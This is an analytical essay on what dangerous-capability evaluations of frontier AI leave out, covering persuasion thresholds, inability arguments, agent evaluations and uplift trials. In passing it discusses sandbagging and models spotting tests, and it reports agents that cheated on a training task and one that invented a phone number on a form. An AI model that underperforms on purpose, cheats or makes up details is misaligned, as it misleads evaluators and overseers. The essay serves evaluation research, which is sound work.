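OpenAI's original safety framework tracked persuasion, among other risks. Its highest threshold, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. Current evidence falls well short of that. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Agreeing with a policy is also much easier than acting against one's interests.

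In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. The company said it did so because the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind and persuasion didn't meet the criteria. It said it would handle persuasion through other measures, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. thezvi accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

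Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite five months later, adding a capability threshold for harmful manipulation because a model with strong manipulative abilities could be misused to cause large-scale harm. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues were part of this work.

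The threshold remains in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company updated in April. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. The framework doesn't specify how large a change in opinion would count as substantial. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

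The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The worry is that influence over large populations or important decision-makers, especially when people can't detect it, could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it must include manipulation in its risk assessment.

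The code has brought the subject back into OpenAI's official documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian requirements, covers harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The framework sets out detailed capability levels for cyberattacks and weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing before release.

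The evidence partly supports OpenAI. Only real use can show how often persuasive messages reach people, and reach made a large difference in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. But monitoring begins after the public is already using the model. It can't replace measuring how persuasive the model is once a conversation starts, which researchers can do before release with consenting adults.

Monitoring by the developer also offers no protection if the developer is doing the persuading. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders should regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers shift politically. This could expose a broad change in the chatbot's instructions, because even covert persuasion has to appear in the text. It would be much less likely to catch a chatbot that tried to persuade only certain users.

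## Which omissions matter most for safety?

The omissions that matter most for safety are those most likely to make a false inability argument look sound. An inability argument is a claim that a model couldn't cause a harm even if nobody restrained it. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, gives the analogy of a diamond that is safe from a robber because the robber is an infant who can't walk, rather than because he is in jail or doesn't steal. They matter most because AI developers were relying mainly on inability arguments, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed.

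### The inability argument and its weak points

The argument has four premises:

1. Necessity: the harm requires a certain ability.
2. Measurement: the test measures that ability.
3. Elicitation: the testers saw the model at its best.
4. Failure: the model failed the test.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which someone with no technical training uses a model to attack critical national infrastructure. The attack requires finding and exploiting software flaws, so evaluators give the model hacking puzzles where it must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They set the pass mark at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model stays below that mark despite thorough elicitation, the developer concludes that it can't make a novice as dangerous as an apprentice.

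Each of the main omissions can undermine one of the premises. So can leaving out research judgement, which is the ability to decide which ideas are worth pursuing and what the results mean.

| Omitted task | Premise it undermines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working with other parties | Elicitation | One agent fails, but a team of agents succeeds |
| Results that come late | Measurement | One conversation does no harm, but a year of conversations does |
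| Physical action | Necessity | The model can't do laboratory work, but its user hires a technician |
| Persuading real people | Measurement | The model can't persuade another model, but it can persuade an employee |
| Research judgement | Failure | The model fails, but it helps to build a successor that passes |

An omission can also undermine more than one premise. For example, a model that can't steal a password may persuade an employee to hand it over, which makes hacking unnecessary. *Safety Cases* also requires that the model remain incapable for as long as people use it, even if it learns from its users or someone modifies it.

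To check elicitation, both guides recommend fine-tuning the model, which here means training it on examples of the task done well. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. But the examples may be poor, and Goemans and colleagues warn that a government with a private collection of software flaws could train the model better than the evaluators can. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in 2024 models. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which a model would have to do to underperform only in tests.

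The failure premise needs more attempts than evaluators usually make. If a model fails all of $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate $r$ that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05$$

If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures.

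Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability instead of treating it as true. If the four premises are independent and each is 90% likely to hold, the probability that all four hold is about 66%. If one fails, the model could still be harmless, but the test would no longer be evidence of that.

Goemans and colleagues also recommend testing the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less reliable for models than for people. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. A model might therefore succeed on a route that looks hard to a human expert even after failing on one that looks easy.

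### A threat with five steps

Suppose criminals plan to use a model to cut off a city's water and demand a ransom. In this invented threat model, the plan needs five things to go right, and evaluators have tested two of them. The percentages are illustrative.

| Step | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in the water company's software (tested) | 90% | 90% |
| Talk an employee into approving a login (untested) | Unknown | Unknown |
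| Move through the network to the control system (tested) | 1% | 90% |
| Operate the pumps so that the water stops (untested) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Keep the water off for three days despite repairs (untested) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Highest possible chance of completing all five | 0.9% | 81% |

If $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of completing the whole plan is

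$$P = p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5$$

No factor can exceed one, so $P$ can't exceed the product of the tested factors. For the earlier model, that product is $0.9 \times 0.01$, or 0.9%. Its failure in the network makes the plan very unlikely to succeed even if the model is perfect at deception and engineering, so the developer can leave the other steps untested.

The later model passes both tests, so the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from zero to 81%. It is 0.6% if the model succeeds at each untested step 20% of the time, and 41% if it succeeds at each 80% of the time. The test results are the same in both cases, so any claim that this model is safe depends on steps nobody has tested. The OpenAI models' success on AISI's hardest cyber range suggests that models have recently moved closer to this situation in network attacks.

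The earlier model's failure is reassuring only if the criminals can't complete that step another way. If they had a 30% chance of finding a hacker who was certain to complete it for them, the upper limit on their chance of success would rise from 0.9% to 28%. Even without a hacker, attacking 200 similar companies would give them an 84% chance of at least one success if the untested steps always worked and failed attempts had no consequences.

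A developer can lower the limit most easily by testing the necessary step that the model is most likely to fail. If the later model could persuade an employee only 2% of the time, the limit would fall from 81% to 1.6%. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly. Choosing such a task is legitimate if the harm requires it, but misleading if the task is harder than what an attacker would have to do.

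When a model scores zero on a task, evaluators can split the task into smaller ones. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends this for tasks that are too hard for current models. A model that completes four parts out of five is closer to having the dangerous capability than one that completes none, though both fail the full task.

### What makes an omission important?

The more severe the harm, the less uncertainty is tolerable. *Safety Cases* recommends setting lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes and cites aviation regulators, who use a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 AI safety benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for their levels.

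An untested ability also matters more if the harm requires it and criminals can't buy it elsewhere. For example, a model's skill at deceiving people by phone adds little for a criminal who needs one call and can pay a con artist to make it, but it adds more for one who needs a million calls and can't hire enough people.

An evaluator does not need to test an ability separately if tests of other abilities predict it well.

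Finally, an omission is less dangerous if warning signs come before serious harm. Goemans and colleagues rely on such signs for new kinds of cyberattack, which evaluators can't list in advance. They propose that developers monitor how people use a model and withdraw it if new dangers appear. But they acknowledge that harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies.

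Severity and necessity depend on the threat. The other criteria can be applied more generally, though the answers are judgements based on limited evidence.

| Omitted ability | Can people be paid to supply it? | Do tested scores predict it? | Does warning come before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with other parties | Often, but not on the scale of thousands of agents | Poorly | Usually, except in a planned attack |
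| Achieving good long-term results | Yes | Poorly | Usually, because the harm builds up slowly |
| Physical action | Yes, but a technician may refuse or go to the police | Poorly, from written tests | Sometimes, for example through suspicious orders |
| Persuading real people | For a few targets, not for millions | Poorly, when the target is a model | Often for fraud, less often for covert influence |
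| Research judgement | Rarely, because few people have it | Unclear | Perhaps inside the company, rarely outside it |

For the most severe harms, this suggests that research judgement is the most important omission. It is scarce and hard to infer from other scores, and outsiders may not notice when a model acquires it. Working with other parties comes next, because a model that can recruit people or coordinate agents can make up for abilities it lacks. Physical action is third because some of the worst harms require it, but it can often be bought. Persuasion is fourth because researchers can already test much of it on consenting adults. Long-term results come last because slow harm usually leaves time to respond. That time is useful only if somebody is measuring the harm, so long studies can run after release but should not be skipped.

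The order changes with the threat model:

| Threat | Most important omission | Next |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known biological weapon | Physical action | Working with other parties |
| A skilled team designs a new biological weapon | Research judgement | Physical action |
| Criminals attack a defended network | Working with other parties, including defenders | Persuasion |
| A fraudster or government manipulates people on a large scale | Persuasion | Long-term results |
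| AI speeds up its own development | Research judgement | Working with other parties |
| Users become dependent on a chatbot | Long-term results | Persuasion |

Research judgement matters little to the novice with a known weapon because other people have already made the discoveries. The skilled team can do the laboratory work but may not know which of many ideas could succeed, so research judgement matters a great deal to them. Long-term results go from least to most important when the harm is gradual change in people, because no short test can detect it.

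### Does research judgement deserve first place?

Research judgement is arguably the most important omission, because it could supply all the other missing abilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems discover improvements that make the next systems more capable, and those systems discover more. With enough computing power, many copies could work in parallel around the clock. Safety research might speed up less, because progress in it is harder to measure, and governments might not speed up at all. A test result showing that a model was harmless would then go out of date much sooner.

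Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering rather than generating or choosing research ideas. They cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models still trail experts where feedback is slow and the work requires judgement.

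AI research may already be accelerating. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

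METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, less than a year away. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of what METR used came from tasks with clear answers. METR's study therefore provides little evidence about the research judgement that such an extrapolation depends on.

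One reason for doubt is that faster coding can speed up research only so far. Kwa has modelled what happens if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, though others at METR disagree with the modelling. In the simplest version, coding takes up a share $c$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times faster:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

If coding is half of the work, even instant coding can only double the pace. A doubled pace could therefore mean that coding now takes almost no time but judgement hasn't improved, in which case the acceleration would soon level off. It could also mean that AI has begun to take over the rest of the work, in which case the acceleration might continue. These possibilities have very different consequences for safety, and only a test of research judgement could distinguish them. That is a better reason to put this test first than the doubling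 itself, which is consistent with both possibilities.

One argument for putting interaction first is that AI systems increasingly work alongside other AI systems. Two agents can each serve their users well and still produce a bad result together, as with the overnight jobs. *Safety Cases* considers it generally impractical to apply safety arguments for individual systems to a large collection of them. Twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before varying their instructions. Few evaluators look for surprises in such groups. Yu and colleagues found that only two of 210 benchmarks search for entirely unforeseen risks, and one of the risks discovered this way was herding among agents.

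This is a strong argument for testing groups of agents, but a weaker one for testing them before research judgement. Many coordination failures show up in ordinary use while they are still small, and simple management rules fixed some of those that researchers studied. The exceptions are teams of agents assembled for an attack and large numbers of agents responding to the same event at once, where the first visible failure could be serious.

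For biological weapons, physical action is the most important omission, because even a well-judged design can't infect anybody until someone makes the pathogen. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory, which suggests that in mid-2025 the difficulty of laboratory work still held back people without training.

Developers can't assume that every dangerous user is a novice. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company's wording doesn't make clear whether the scientists intended to make a weapon.

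The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of these abilities would have such sudden effects. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that adopting a technology takes much longer than inventing it. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Hospitals and power companies have to satisfy regulators, insurers and their own staff before they let AI make important decisions. On this view, a new ability does limited harm at first, and society can use the delay to watch how people use AI and strengthen its defences.

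Widespread use doesn't refute this. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that adoption had been faster than for the personal computer. But asking a chatbot for a recipe is different from putting it in charge of a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about harms that depend on cautious organisations handing over control, such as coordination failures among agents that run a supply chain.

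Arguments that adoption will be slow are less convincing for criminals, who need no regulator's approval, and for AI companies, which can use a new model before anyone else does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI already generates half of the new code at Google. Both groups still face some delays, because criminals have to make their tools work on real targets and AI companies have limited computing power for experiments. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to rank long-term results lower on the list, but a weak reason to rank research judgement lower.

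### What developers do when they can't rule an ability out

A developer whose model is like the later one in the water example can't honestly report that the model is incapable. The developer can treat the model as either safe or dangerous until someone proves otherwise.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes biological tests that included long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and trials of how much the model could help people acquire biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave the level of help covered by its third safety level, ASL-3, so as a precaution it released the model in May 2025 with that level's safeguards.

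Filters that stop dangerous requests also stop harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to bar work with both peaceful and military uses, such as virology and toxicology.

Whether such a restriction is worthwhile depends on what it prevents. Suppose that safeguards cost $50 million a year in lost research and that a disaster would cost $100 billion. The safeguards are worth having if they lower the annual chance of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. No existing evaluation can measure a probability that small, so a developer facing such a harm has to decide mainly by how severe it would be and roughly how plausible it is.

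Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce human experts, and released it with expanded biological safeguards.

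Comparing each model with the previous one saves time, but modest improvements add up. If five successive models were each 15% better than the last, the fifth would be about twice as good as the original. The comparison is safe only if the developer also measures each model against a fixed standard.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2, based partly on exercises in which people worked with the model for up to 16 hours. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

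By these estimates, the model cut about three weeks of work to two days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, including the best one overall, which came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas.

Anthropic's conclusion therefore relies heavily on the model's poor research judgement. The evidence that this is an obstacle to making a weapon is fairly convincing, because even a team of experts didn't make up for the weakness. But the team had only 16 hours. People who wanted to make a weapon could spend months discarding the model's bad ideas, and the exercise can't show how far they would get.

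Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have put the model above the threshold. Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that these tests would reveal the change beforehand. The doubt is reasonable, because a new scaffold or a better way of checking ideas could suddenly raise the same model's feasibility scores from poor to good. For now, CB-2 isn't the only protection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable 5.2, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

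Anthropic has been less cautious about AI research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse. In September, the Opus 5.5 system card stated that the model was far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI.

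Anthropic is close to that mark by METR's later figures. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 2.5. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz disputes the company's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed its threshold for automated research. Restricting the use of AI in research would slow Anthropic's own work, which may make caution harder here than in biology. But if the company applied the standard it used for Opus 4, it would treat the threshold as crossed until it could rule that out.

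## How can the omitted tasks be tested, and at what cost?

Evaluators can test what benchmarks leave out by watching an agent do a real job, comparing people who have AI with people who don't, reading a company's internal records, questioning experts, or seeing what happens after release. Most of these methods cost far more than running a benchmark. Questioning experts is the cheapest but also the least reliable.

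### Watching an agent do a real job

Kapoor and colleagues describe open-world evaluations by five criteria:

1. The task takes place in the real world, not in a sandbox.
2. It would take a person days or weeks.
3. There is only one task, or a small set.
4. People can step in when the agent gets stuck.
5. Researchers judge the attempt mainly by studying the agent's logs, the records of its actions, not by averaging scores.

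An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Claude worked in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the project because it was a single long task that people judged by reading the record. They also count Project Vend and the AI Village.

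Their own first experiment tested whether an agent could publish an iPhone app. They asked for a simple app because many benchmarks already test coding. They were interested in the rest of the job, which included signing the app, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and passing a review by people the agent didn't control. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, an email account, an Apple developer account and a scaffold called OpenClaw.

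The agent built a breathing exercise app and submitted it to Apple in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it after ten days. The attempt cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had decided. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

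People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions dealt with Apple's requirements or faults in the setup, such as a scaffold crash. The fifth was avoidable, since the researchers had already given the agent the login details it couldn't find. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form when it could have asked for the real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers noticed the number only when they later reviewed the logs. The finished app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

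A coding benchmark would have ended when the app ran, so it would not have revealed the invented number or the agent's ability to get through Apple's process. That ability matters because spammers could use it. Setting up the agent took eight hours of human work and about $50, but a spammer would only have to do this once. After that, a thousand apps at $25 each would cost $25,000, plus the cost of running the agent while it waited. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published. The experiment is weaker evidence about how well agents deal with other people, since Apple's reviewers raised no objections for the agent to answer.

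### Testing agents on unpublished research

Research judgement is harder to test, because few people can tell whether an answer to a new question is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same problems, then graded the agents' work.

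One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with $3,000 to spend on using the model and more for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' engineering was adequate. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. But they dropped promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

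The agents also had access to AI reviewers, including one that could see only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats, although they needed to redesign the experiments. This suggests they were better at finding faults than at deciding what to do about them. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train agents to do better research, and the weakness might not last long. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

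The usual way to judge AI-written research is to submit it to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote it. This avoids prejudice against AI, but acceptance depends a lot on luck. When NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one out of ten will be accepted.

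The authors who graded the agents' work knew that AI had written it, and they may have preferred their own approach. Such bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because both papers broke the conference's page limit and the AI reviewers also rated them poorly. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. Neither model is now among the strongest, so the experiment will need to be repeated with newer ones.

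### What can one attempt prove?

Open-world evaluations have tiny samples. If a model succeeds in its only attempt, its true success rate could be as low as 5%, by the same 95% standard as before, though one success is still enough for a warning. If it fails twice, the rate could still be as high as 78%, so two failures give only very weak statistical support to an inability argument.

Kirgis and colleagues could see from the logs, but not from the numbers, that agents failed in the same way on both questions. This makes it less likely that the agents were unlucky, though how much less likely is a matter of judgement. Logs can also be too long for anyone to read in full. Kapoor and colleagues published theirs so that others could check their interpretation.

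Repeating an open-world evaluation exactly is often impossible. For example, Apple may change its rules, or a later agent may find an account of the first attempt online. Kapoor and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for comparing models. Kirgis and colleagues can repeat their design with other unpublished papers, but each paper needs authors who are willing and able to spend days grading.

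Human help can also make it unclear what the agent achieved. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed on their own and cheated. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded. Crediting the agent alone would be misleading, but so would recording a failure, because someone misusing the agent could guide it too. Evaluators should decide beforehand what help is allowed and record every intervention. Having to give the agent the idea that solves the problem reveals far more about its limits than having to restart a crashed program.

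### Does it matter if the model knows it's a test?

Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were testing it. They think hiding a test is becoming hopeless because models are getting better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Telling the agent also let them explain when it could ask for help.

They argue that a model's awareness of being tested matters most in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test may behave badly elsewhere. Awareness matters less in tests of capability, because a model that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

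This is right about successes, but inability arguments rely on failures. Those failures could be sandbagging, so awareness can matter as much for these arguments as it does for alignment. An agent that stops with half its budget left might have poor judgement or be holding back, and its final score would be the same either way. In the research experiment, poor judgement is the more likely explanation, because Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results.

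A model can also do a task differently when it knows it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their agent may have invented the phone number because it knew it was in a test. A model might also take more care in a test than it would for an ordinary customer. Its success would still show that it can do the task, but a business could not count on the same care in everyday use.

### Comparing people with and without AI

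When the threat is a person who uses AI, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful capability uplift, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They recommend comparing at least three conditions, in which people work without AI, the AI works without people, and people work with the AI. The main measure is a ratio:

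$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

The AI-only condition shows whether the person contributes to the result. Suppose 10% of people succeed alone and 50% succeed with AI, so $U$ is 5. If the AI alone also succeeds 50% of the time, the people may only be passing on its answers, and their lack of skill doesn't reduce the danger. If the AI alone succeeds only 10% of the time, the danger comes from combining the two. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had no AI-only condition because a chatbot can't do physical lab work.

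A ratio of two success rates is easy to understand but doesn't show how many more people succeed. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give a ratio of 5, but among a thousand people the first adds 40 successes and the second adds 800. Evaluators should therefore publish both success rates.

The ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, that warning can be false. If 2% of people could do a task unaided, there would still be a 36% chance that nobody in a group of 50 would succeed.

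Overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. They give a fivefold increase as an example. If $p_1$ is the success rate without AI and $p_2$ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{13\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

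In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the success rate without AI was 6.6%. At that baseline, a new trial would need about 53 people per group to detect a fivefold increase, but about 530 to detect a doubling. With 39 laboratory sessions per person, as in that trial, detecting a fivefold increase would take roughly 4,100 sessions in total, and detecting a doubling would take 41,000. Setting the limit at a fivefold increase therefore saves a great deal of money, but a doubling could still be serious if many people were trying.

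Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to set a limit in advance and show that the uplift falls below it, rather than accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. The pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues could plausibly be as high as 2.62, so it would support a claim that uplift was less than fivefold, but not that it was less than twofold.

Trials like this take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using the results of earlier trials. A developer would run a new trial as a spot check or when the prediction exceeded a limit. This would save time, but it depends on the same benchmarks that leave tasks out. If a new model had improved mainly at something the benchmarks don't test, its predicted uplift would be too low to trigger a trial.

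### Does a proxy predict the real task?

An uplift trial for a dangerous task needs a harmless proxy, and evaluators can partly check whether a proxy predicts the real task. They can run a set of models on both a proxy and a safe real task, work out the relationship between the two scores from some of the models, and test whether it predicts the other models' results on the real task. For example, the proxy could use simulated customers and the real task human customers.

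A common measure of such predictions is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is a model's real result, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average real result. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the proxy does no better than guessing the average every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring a value above 0.25, for example, on tasks that are similar to the proxy but distinct from it.

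That is a weak standard for a safety decision. If models' real success rates typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, predictions from a proxy that only just passes would still typically be off by about 17 points. Such a proxy might help an evaluator choose which models to test further, but it couldn't show that a particular model was harmless.

Even a good proxy needs rechecking, because once developers train models on it, scores can rise without any improvement on the real task. Evaluators also can't test the most dangerous tasks directly, so they always have to infer how a model would perform on them from how it performs on safe ones. That inference is easier to defend when the tasks require the same skills. For example, growing harmless cells is closer to weapons work than answering questions about cells, though it's still only part of that work.

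### Letting outsiders read a company's records

Some evidence exists only inside AI companies. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic is the most detailed public example of an outside evaluator gaining access to it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or more than half a year of one person's time, to study one question about one company.

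Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes data on the computing power used in training, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models. METR did learn when each one became available to most employees, which put them on the same timeline as the public models. From the public models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed much apart from a single jump, but the internal models make a lasting acceleration look more plausible.

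Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that privately, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement wasn't false, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

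Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were meant to protect information that could help competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

One of the gaps matters directly for Anthropic's safety framework. The company's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires a doubled pace of progress and a plausible case that AI caused it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. But Cotra, who works at METR and wasn't part of the project, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI. The public can see only part of the evidence for the pace of progress, and hardly any evidence that AI caused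 it.

Redactions caused less trouble in earlier reviews. METR (2025) judged the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risks to be justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except what the report noted. Research acceleration is more sensitive, because competitors would like evidence of how a company speeds up its work. Companies are therefore likely to redact most heavily on this subject, which is also where outsiders most need the evidence.

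METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and had sole control of its conclusions. It also disclosed reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. A government could reduce this dependence by reading the full evidence in confidence, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena that evidence.

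### Asking experts

Where no test exists, evaluators can ask experts in the field for structured forecasts. They define an event precisely, have each expert estimate its probability before hearing anyone else's estimate, combine the estimates, and score them once the result is known. This takes a few hours of each expert's time and can cover steps that are unethical or impossible to test.

Kirgis and colleagues did this with 12 of their own coauthors before sharing any results. Some questions had fewer answers.

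| Question about the research agents | What the coauthors expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Would a paper earn at least a weak acceptance? | 30% chance (median) | Both rejected |
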